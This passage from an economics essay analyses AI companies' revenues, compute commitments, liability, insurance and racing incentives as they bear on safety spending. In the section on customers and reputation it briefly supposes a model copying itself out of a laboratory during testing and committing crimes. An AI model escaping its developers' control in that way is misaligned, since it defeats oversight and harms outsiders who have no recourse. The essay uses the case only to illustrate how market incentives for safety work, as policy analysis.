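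The cloud providers look most like landlords when they sell AI companies' models to other businesses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude through a provider such as Amazon, brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Varoufakis thinks a business that gets a tenth of its revenue through Google is already trapped. By that standard Anthropic is trapped too, although a bank that wanted Claude badly enough could still buy it directly from Anthropic. The providers' rent depends on their commission and on what it costs them to sell and support Claude.

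### The AI companies' accounts

Anthropic's accounts can resemble a landlord's or a struggling manufacturer's, depending on which costs are counted. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. Kahn reports that answering customers' requests cost $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales, which left a high margin. But Anthropic also spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models.

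If Anthropic could stop the research and keep its customers, most of that $9.7 billion would become profit, and calling that profit rent would be reasonable. So far it clearly can't. Users' dislike of several of its models slowed its growth within a single quarter, so the research is closer to a recurring cost of staying in the market.

Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, after rising 144 per cent the quarter before. Operating expenses rose faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the expenses include $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and pay in shares, Anthropic made a profit equal to 15 per cent of revenue. The quarter's net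 loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but it came mostly from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares, so it is little evidence of whether selling AI is profitable.

OpenAI is further from breaking even than Anthropic. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that its quarterly revenue grew almost 50 per cent, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The adjusted loss excludes another $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The two companies' revenues are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales.

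Anthropic and OpenAI are behaving like companies that face competition. Both are cutting prices. In its filing, Anthropic attributes about $600 million of lost revenue between the second and third quarters to cheaper new models and contractual discounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts". Anthropic also passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter.

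### What $900 billion of commitments does

In early November, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and a later amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest spread over the following fifteen years. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

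A commitment of this kind fixes a cost that would otherwise rise and fall with sales. Suppose a company sells $150 million of AI services a month and rents $100 million of computing to provide them. If it halves its sales and can also halve its computing, it still makes $25 million a month. If it has to pay the full $100 million, it loses $25 million.

If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have trouble meeting its commitments only after the first year. Revenue at the third-quarter pace comes to about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's commitments. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Mowshowitz points out that it has spent very little of what it has raised. It could delay a model by a month, or even have a year of flat revenue, without getting into financial trouble. But from late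 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $68 billion, the gap over that period would be roughly $160 billion, not counting salaries, which is more than the whole reserve.

So the commitments leave Anthropic free to be careful about one release but make it very expensive to stop growing. The company says in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that it plans for a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. This gives Anthropic a real financial cushion, but a slowdown chosen for safety would use up the same cushion.

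Some commitments are firmer than others. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their $1.25-billion-a-month contract on ninety days' notice. Anthropic could perhaps also transfer unwanted capacity to a competitor while computing is scarce. That wouldn't work if every AI company slowed down together, because nobody would want the spare machines. A rule that applied to all of them would remove the fear of losing customers to a faster rival, but each company would still have to pay its bills.

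### Suppliers as shareholders

Many of Anthropic's suppliers also own part of it. Amazon has invested $18 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, in a deal that also committed Anthropic to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Some of the investment therefore returns to the investors as sales.

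After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon was due to hold 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) adds that Amazon could reach 23.8 per cent by converting the rest of its notes at about $2 or $5 a share, compared with the listing price of $83. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, values the two stakes at over $300 billion.

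These stakes bring almost no formal control. Anthropic's prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners, while the founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. The terms of the funding matter more. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Amazon has made up to $20 billion depend on milestones. Broadcom is lending Anthropic the money to rent chips, and the 9 per cent interest is added to the debt. Revenue targets give the people who decide when to release a model another reason not to wait, though they don't require an early release.

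Cross-ownership can also soften competition. When Google wins a customer from Claude with its own AI, Gemini, it loses about a seventh of the profit Anthropic would have made, and perhaps some cloud sales. The effect is probably small today because Anthropic makes little profit. It would grow if Anthropic became very profitable, and Google would then share in whatever rent Anthropic could charge.

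### Varoufakis's forecast

In February 2026, Varoufakis wrote that the big technology companies had realised after DeepSeek that their prospects as sellers of AI subscriptions "were over". He argued that costs were growing exponentially while subscription revenue was growing roughly linearly.

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown sharply since Varoufakis's article appeared on 12 February, so neither business is dying yet. The Information (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue that month at $25 billion, and it had doubled to about $50 billion by the end of September. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic reported $14 billion on the day the article appeared and passed $47 billion in May. Its third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year, nearly five times the February figure.

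The claim about costs has slightly more support. Anthropic's expenses grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter. OpenAI's costs rose by about 25% while its revenue rose by 50%, but it still lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in.

Varoufakis could say that he was writing about profit and that he gave no date. He also expected sellers of AI to turn to cloud rent, and OpenAI did begin showing advertisements in ChatGPT that same month. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that by August the advertisements were bringing in $1 billion a year, about 2 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use. The forecast that selling AI had no future looks wrong so far, and the predicted move to rent has mostly yet to happen.

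He still holds this view. In *Umělá inteligence a iluze produktivity* (2026), a November essay for the Czech newspaper Deník Referendum, he expects Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini to acquire the powers he attributes to Alexa, and the platforms to collect sellers' profits as cloud rent.

### Open models and personal assistants

DeepSeek is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published the trained numbers inside it so that anyone can run a copy. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That limits what a closed model's developer can charge, because customers who are satisfied with the quality of some months ago can get it for little more than the cost of the computing. This is good evidence against lock-in among the model companies. But open models don't weaken the position of Nvidia or Amazon, because even a free model needs chips and somewhere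 to run, and cheaper models may even raise demand for both. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish and download open models.

Many of Anthropic's business customers can also cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic offers them discounts to persuade them to sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, roughly an eightieth of what it has since promised its own suppliers. Its filing reports that existing customers spend about nine times what they did a year earlier. That increase shows that they like the product, but not that they would find it hard to leave.

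The best evidence for lock-in comes from products that people already use every day. Microsoft has put its assistant into Word and Excel, and Google has put Gemini into Gmail and Android phones. An assistant that can read an office's files and calendars, and has permission to act on them, is harder to replace than a chatbot in a browser tab. Years of remembered conversations could have a similar effect, as Varoufakis expects, although a user can ask one chatbot to write down what it knows about them and paste the answer into another. A company can't transfer all its permissions and working habits this way.

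This advantage belongs mainly to Microsoft, Google and Apple, which already had customers before they offered AI. If assistants do become hard to leave, OpenAI and Anthropic might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on better models while the companies that control the phones collect the rent.

### Rent now and rent later

Nvidia is the clearest case of a company earning rent today, though a better chip could take much of that rent away. The large cloud providers collect rent from ordinary businesses and have growing control over how AI reaches its buyers, although AI companies can bargain with several of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending heavily to compete, and the winner might collect rent later. The sign of that would be a company cutting research spending and keeping prices high without losing customers.

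*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, by the economist Pascal Stiefenhofer (2025), tries to model that later stage. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the work people do. Output depends on human labour, AI labour, human-owned capital and AI capital, with exponents α, β, γ and δ that measure how much each contributes. In the simplest version, the share of income going to AI labour and capital is

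S = (β + δ) / (α + β + γ + δ)

Stiefenhofer presents this as showing how AI gradually shifts economic power away from people. But the formula no longer contains the amounts of labour and capital, so if the four exponents are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, AI receives 40 per cent of income whether there are a thousand AI workers or a billion. The share rises only if β or δ rises, which the model assumes rather than explains. The model also doesn't separate rent from an ordinary return, so it can't show whether the owners of AI would face competition.

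Premise 2 is therefore about half right. Control of access extends to the supply of AI, through chips and to a lesser degree the cloud, but there is little sign yet that it extends to the people and businesses who use the models. The companies with the most secure incomes are mostly suppliers and investors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to decide whether a new model is safe to release, have customers who can leave and bills they can't easily cut.

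## Harm the developer does not pay for

A company with bills to pay and customers who can leave has good reason to avoid an accident that would cost it a lot of money, but less reason if the losses would fall mainly on other people. According to Premise 3, much of the harm from AI falls mainly on people other than the developer. A small model shows how much that could matter.

### A model of safety spending

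Suppose a company spends s million dollars on safety before it releases an AI system. With no spending, the chance of an accident would be p₀. Each extra million cuts whatever risk remains by the same proportion, at a rate k, so the chance after spending s is p₀e^(−ks). An accident does damage D. The company bears a share λ of that damage through lawsuits, fines and lost sales, and other people bear the rest. The company chooses s to make its own expected cost as small as possible:

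s + λ · p₀ · e^(−ks) · D

It should keep spending until another dollar on safety saves it only a dollar of expected losses. That happens when λ · k · p₀ · D · e^(−ks) = 1, which gives

s\* = ln(λ · k · p₀ · D) / k

If the formula gives a negative number, the company spends nothing.

Suppose p₀ is 10 per cent, D is $10 billion and k is 0.01 per million dollars, so that every $69 million spent halves the risk. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of k for any AI company.

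| Company's share of the damage (λ) | Safety spending | Risk of an accident | Expected damage | Company's part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $230 million | 1% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 0.5 | $161 million | 2% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 0.2 | $69 million | 5% | $500 million | $100 million |
| 0.1 | nothing | 10% | $1,000 million | $100 million |

A company that bears a fifth of the damage spends $161 million less on safety than one that bears all of it, which raises other people's expected losses by $400 million. A company that bears a tenth or less does no safety work, even though spending $230 million on it would prevent $900 million of expected damage.

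The company's expected loss is $100 million in every row, because as it pays for a smaller share of the harm, it lets the risk rise just enough to offset the difference. A company's legal bills are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous its products are.

A company that bears all the damage can still spend too little on safety if it underestimates the risk. Suppose its founders think p₀ is 1 per cent when it is 10. Under the formula, they would then spend nothing, even at λ = 1. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) includes overconfident founders among the things that distort safety decisions in AI. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the claim is plausible because young industries attract optimists. The model also leaves out rivals, who can make a week of testing cost more than the testers' salaries.

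### What makes the company's share small

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. If a company with $2 billion could cause $10 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a fifth of it, so λ is at most 0.2. If the possible damage rose to $100 billion, full responsibility would make the company spend about $460 million on safety, but it would keep spending $69 million because it can lose only its $2 billion.

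Trout asked whether AI companies could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. He considered start-ups a different matter, including Anthropic, which had revenue of about $2 billion a year. That part of his analysis is out of date, because Anthropic now takes in about $2 billion every eleven days and could pay a $20 billion judgment from its reserves, although its suppliers have claims on the same money. It could not pay for a pandemic, which can cause trillions of dollars in damage.

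A company pays nothing for harm that nobody can trace to it, even if it could easily afford to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes weaker incentives to invest in safety where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to connect to its source. For example, a pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using messages written by a chatbot will probably never learn that a chatbot wrote them, let alone which company developed it. If one such case in twenty were traced to the developer, λ would be at most 0.05, and the company in the table would do nothing about the fraud.

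Buyers who can't judge safety also lower λ, because they don't pay more for a safer product or avoid a dangerous one. A programmer can tell within an hour whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. In the economic research that Trout reviews, companies take less care when their customers are less able to judge a product's safety.

Contracts and legal costs further reduce the share of harm that developers pay for. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI that gives legal help, notes that providers often limit their liability in their terms of service. Many of their users turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer, and they would need one to sue.

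### Customers and reputation

Economists reasonably object that a company whose product hurts its own customers loses them or has to charge them less, even if nobody sues. Trout therefore separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. If an AI system gives its user bad advice or crashes a client's computers, the developer loses some revenue. If a model copies itself out of a laboratory during testing and commits crimes, the victims are not customers who can take their business elsewhere.

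Business customers are the most likely to punish bad products, and they supply most of Anthropic's revenue. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how their demands reach the developer. In the paper, a developer supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. When the chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, it damages the agency's reputation but not the developer's. But a safer model saves the agencies money, so they will pay more for access, and each agency negotiates its fee with the developer.

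The developer gets back only part of the value of its safety work because the agencies keep the rest of the savings. If it gets half, its λ for this kind of harm is about 0.5. Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little, while competition pushes the agencies to invest more than would be best for the industry's profits. By this logic, a developer with more bargaining power has more reason to make its model safe, which conflicts with the idea that market power makes companies careless. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the result shouldn't be applied to them, because a travel agency that will pay for a chatbot that gets refunds right has no reason to pay for one that refuses to help terrorists.

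Some developers have raised their own λ to win customers. In 2023 Google's cloud business promised to protect customers against certain copyright claims over its AI, and in May 2025 it added AI to an insurance programme it runs with Munich Re, Beazley and Chubb. A client worried about a lawsuit can ask for such a promise, but nobody negotiates one for the pensioner.

Reputation seems to be an erratic check on the harm AI companies do to outsiders, though people may avoid a company that disgusts them. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a factual error about a space telescope. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted praise of Hitler, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth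 up to $200 million. The department had presumably chosen xAI before the scandal, but it didn't reverse its decision. Both cases suggest that buyers and investors care most about how good the product is.

A disaster at one AI company would also damage the others. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that turned much of the American public against nuclear power. Each company would lose from its own disaster but would ignore its rivals' losses.

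### Courts

Courts can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, and have done so when the victims could prove who harmed them and how. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a suit over pirated books it had downloaded. The plaintiffs could trace the harm because the books had identifiable titles and owners and Anthropic had kept the copies.

Claims about what a model writes are harder to win. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users about false answers and Walters could show no damage. The same month, a federal judge in Florida let a suit over a chatbot's alleged role in a teenager's death go ahead, so developers can't count on winning early.

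Holding the developer liable is even harder when a user commits the crime. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts widely accept that defence, λ for deliberate misuse will be close to zero.

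Two developments could make developers pay for more of the harm their products cause. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect countless court fights over AI in which lawyers can draw on a huge paper trail. Stored conversations and internal warnings help a victim show what the company knew, though they also give a company worried about lawsuits a reason to write fewer warnings down. The European Union has revised its product liability law to cover software, including AI, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. Under the new rules, a victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless.

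In October 2026, a bipartisan group of US senators called for the makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when somebody misuses it. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

All of this applies only after harm has occurred. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* describes lawyers' doubts that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe, and recovery in a later suit would be limited by the company's assets.

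### Insurance

An insurer covers a company's losses in return for a premium. The company still has a reason to spend on safety if doing so lowers its premium, but it loses that reason if the premium stays the same whatever it does. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

Compulsory insurance can have more effect on a company that couldn't pay its victims, because the company pays in advance, through its premium, for damage beyond its assets. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies with little to lose took less care, and that requiring insurance reduced this problem.

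So far insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI. In August 2026, Rosanes counted 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force in the United States and found no admitted product, meaning one approved by state regulators, to replace the lost cover (*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, 2026). By September, a standard exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies (Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, 2026). Some British insurers are now writing AI cover explicitly into their policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*), while American insurers still concentrate on excluding it.

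Ordinary businesses that use AI, such as building contractors, hold most of these policies, so the exclusions leave them with the loss and don't directly change what OpenAI pays. A contractor who understands this may insist on a safer product, which would make the exclusion helpful, but one who doesn't may go bankrupt and leave the victim with nothing. The exclusions don't prove that AI is very dangerous, because insurers also avoid risks they can't estimate. They also have good reason to fear that a single faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

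Specialist cover does exist. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists policies from Armilla with a limit of $25 million and from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, with a limit of $50 million. The larger policy depends on an audit, which is how insurance ought to encourage safety. But $50 million would cover only 0.5% of the cost of the $10 billion accident in the model.

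The gap is wider for catastrophes. Trout thinks existing insurance policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures. He wants the law to require the leading developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a single insurer they jointly own, and he doesn't expect them to do so voluntarily.

### Waymo

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is a case where λ is high. Its crashes happen on public streets, in view of witnesses and the cars' own cameras. Waymo owns the cars and runs the software, so it can't blame a driver or a customer's bad instructions. Alphabet can afford to pay for any crash. Waymo also needs permits, and the officials who issue them can restrict where its cars drive or take them off the road.

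Its competitor Cruise lost far more from a single accident than the victim's injuries could have cost it in court, so Cruise's λ was well above 1. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, accusing it of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's taxis a year later.

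In Waymo's comparisons, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The company has an obvious interest in that result, but it has to report its crashes to the government, so outsiders can check much of the comparison.

Markets can protect people who are not customers quite well if the harm is visible, the company responsible is obvious and an official can stop the business. Waymo is an example, since most people its cars could hit are not its customers. None of these conditions reliably holds when a language model helps a criminal. The crime may come months later, the criminal may have used three models, and the company's other customers will notice nothing.

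### Airlines, reactors and nursing homes

Older industries offer better evidence than AI on whether pursuing profit makes companies careless, because they have decades of accidents to count.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year. Rose allowed for flight length, foreign routes, Alaskan weather and general improvements in safety. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the accident rate was 7.4 per cent lower. For a typical airline of the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

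The effect is small and the basic estimate is only borderline statistically significant, but it grew stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This makes it unlikely that good management alone explains the link between profits and safety. The link was strongest at small airlines and unclear at large ones, perhaps because large airlines could borrow more easily or because the regulator watched them more closely.

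Rose's finding is about companies that are short of money, not greedy ones. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in, so the finding would be worrying if investors stopped covering its losses. While they keep paying, OpenAI is more like the large airlines.

Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal and a small saving could decide whether it got there. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously traded safety for the target. If the same holds in AI, it matters for Anthropic, because Google and Amazon have tied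 tens of billions of dollars of its funding to revenue targets and milestones.

Nuclear power offers a more direct test. Around 2001, utilities with state-regulated prices sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies that charged market prices for electricity. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that the utilities kept. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every reactor.

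Some officials had feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman found fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers, while output rose by about 10 percentage points. She called the safety estimates noisy because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and found much smaller improvements in emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. The evidence that the sales improved safety is therefore shaky, but neither analysis found that the sales made safety worse.

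Her explanation is that a reactor earns a lot of money while it runs, so an owner that sells at market prices loses heavily when an incident shuts the reactor down. The old utilities could recover their costs through regulated prices, so they had less to lose. She warned that this incentive depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that it may fail at a plant about to close for good. She could not measure the risk of a meltdown, and she thought the owners' limited liability left them with too little reason to prevent one.

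The nuclear industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit. The economists Wolak and Taylor credit it with monitoring thoroughly and creating strong incentives to reduce risk.

Little of this applies to AI without outside intervention. A near miss at a reactor stops the sale of electricity, but an AI company keeps earning money from its existing models when a new one behaves dangerously in a test. If a regulator could suspend sales after a near miss, AI companies would face incentives closer to those of reactor owners, and Hausman's results suggest that profit-seeking owners would respond to them.

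Nursing homes are the worst case for defenders of profit. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. These firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, to make a high return within a few years. All the homes in the study were for-profit, so it compares ordinary profit incentives with very strong ones.

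Gupta and colleagues counted deaths among 4.2 million short-stay patients during the stay and the next 90 days. In a simple comparison, deaths were about 2 per cent higher after a buyout, but the new owners had also started taking healthier patients, which hid part of the harm. Because people tend to choose the nearest home, the researchers corrected for this by comparing patients who lived closer to a private-equity home with similar patients who lived closer to another one. After this correction, deaths were 11 per cent higher.

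After private equity firms bought nursing homes, hours of care from nursing assistants fell by 3 per cent and interest payments more than tripled. The average home got three-quarters of its revenue from the government, and earlier research had found that patients hardly respond to published quality ratings. The buyouts were not random, so the result may not hold for every home. Gupta and colleagues also mention research in which private equity increased nursing hours at homes facing more competition and reduced them at homes facing less.

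AI has some of the features that made nursing homes dangerous. Users can't see how safe a model is, and the person who pays is often not the person at risk. Large business customers can protect themselves much better than frail patients can, but they don't protect anyone else.

### Removing the profit motive

O'Neill and colleagues propose turning the leading AI laboratories into not-for-profit organisations. If profit were the whole problem, publicly owned ones should have a better record than companies.

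America's nuclear weapons programme had no shareholders, yet Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government* calls the Energy Department's nuclear sites the worst hazardous waste problems in the nation. The federal government owned the sites and contractors ran them. The officials in charge had to deliver material for bombs, secrecy kept the neighbours from finding out what was leaking, and taxpayers later paid for the clean-up. λ was therefore close to zero for the people making the decisions.

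Ordinary public services have a similar problem, though a less extreme one than a Cold War weapons programme. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private organisations under two American environmental laws. Indiana University's summary of the results, *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), reports that public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules and 20 per cent more likely to commit high-priority violations. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations than private ones. Regulators were also 20 per cent less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules than private ones that did.

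Konisky and Teodoro think public bodies find it harder to raise money for repairs, because voters object to higher bills, and can use politics to escape penalties. Konisky warned against treating the study as a simple case for privatisation. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* that managers of public facilities may respond more strongly to regulators, for reasons other than money.

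The nursing homes show that stronger profit incentives can kill people when quality is hard to see, but the public plants show that an organisation without shareholders can still neglect harm it doesn't pay for. A not-for-profit AI laboratory would have one less reason to hurry, but it would still need money and want results, and it would need an inspector it couldn't ignore.

### Which harms markets discourage

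Whether λ is high or low depends much more on the type of harm than on the type of company.

| Harm | How the cost reaches the company | Market pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A model deletes a bank's records | lost contract, claim for damages | strong |
| A driverless car hits a cyclist | lawsuit, loss of permit | strong |
| A developer trains on pirated books | lawsuit by known owners | fairly strong, but late |
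| A chatbot gives a user dangerous advice | lawsuit, if the family finds the conversation | uneven |
| A fraudster uses a chatbot to write messages | hardly at all | weak |
| A model helps to cause a pandemic | ruin of the company | strong, but far too small for the damage |

Both critics and companies tend to overstate their case about the pandemic. Suppose an AI company has $150 billion to lose, and its product has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster if the company does nothing to prevent it. With k at 0.01 as before, the company would spend $271 million on prevention, so it is wrong to say that it has no reason to care. But it would spend $621 million if it had to bear the whole loss. The smaller budget leaves a risk of about 1 in 1,500, more than thirty times the 1 in 50,000 that the larger one leaves. A company can therefore spend a lot on safety and still leave the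 public with much more risk than it should.

A disaster big enough to kill everyone would kill the executives too, which gives them a reason for care that the model leaves out. But an executive who thinks only of himself weighs only his own life, not the other eight billion. He might accept a small chance of dying in return for great wealth or a cure for his own illness, since people take bigger risks for smaller rewards. Everyone else would face the same risk without having agreed to it.

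## Racing between AI companies

A company with no rivals decides how much to spend on safety by weighing the cost of testing against the harm it would have to pay for. When there are rivals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, a company that delays a model for more tests also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Even if every company would prefer a slower pace, they might all release early because each expects the others to.

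Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market first, but they don't usually skip trials to do it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make established industries pay for more of their safety failures. AI companies pay for much less of the harm when the victims are outsiders, so they have less reason to resist the pressure to hurry.

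### One winner

Most later models of AI racing build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, each company has a capability, meaning how fast it could develop powerful AI without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows development, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety level. The company with the highest score wins, and its probability of avoiding disaster equals its safety level.

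The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a company minds losing. When e is 0, the company considers a rival's success as good as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capability and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore cut its safety and overtake unless the leader keeps its own safety down to

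s = Δ / e

or to 1, if the formula gives more than that. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the companies are level, they undercut each other until neither takes any precautions.

In the model, then, the race is most dangerous when it is close. This fits the suggestion that AI companies will be least careful while they are still fighting over territory. But the model has a single finishing line, so it fits a race to one decisive invention better than the monthly competition for customers.

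### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much racing speeds up AI development. The paper covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing to devote to making models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent and customers get the rest.

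Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps some value of its own, and one also wins a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it arrives early.

Suppose that if all three companies took a month longer, the lower danger would raise their expected winnings by 3 per cent. Receiving the money a month later would cost them 0.25 per cent, so they would wait if they decided together. A company that waits alone removes only the danger from its own models, a third of the total, and gains 1 per cent. It loses 0.25 per cent from the delay and 2.5 per cent because a rival is more likely to win the prize. Each company would therefore lose more than it gained by waiting alone, so none of them waits.

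In general, let V be the gain from a month's delay by everyone, r the monthly cost of waiting for money, and N the number of companies. Let π be the prize's share of everything they stand to gain, and κ the strength of the link between arriving early and winning. The companies together would accept the delay if V ≥ r. A company racing against the others accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing company will wait a month only for a gain of at least about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times what the companies would require if they decided together.

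| | Computing spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Under the unrestricted common rule, the companies come close to stopping research. They still finish because Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, so after 69 months they have nearly 3,000 times as much. A rule that delays them by at most a year is much easier to imagine, but it leaves the chance of catastrophe close to one in two.

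### What Gan assumed

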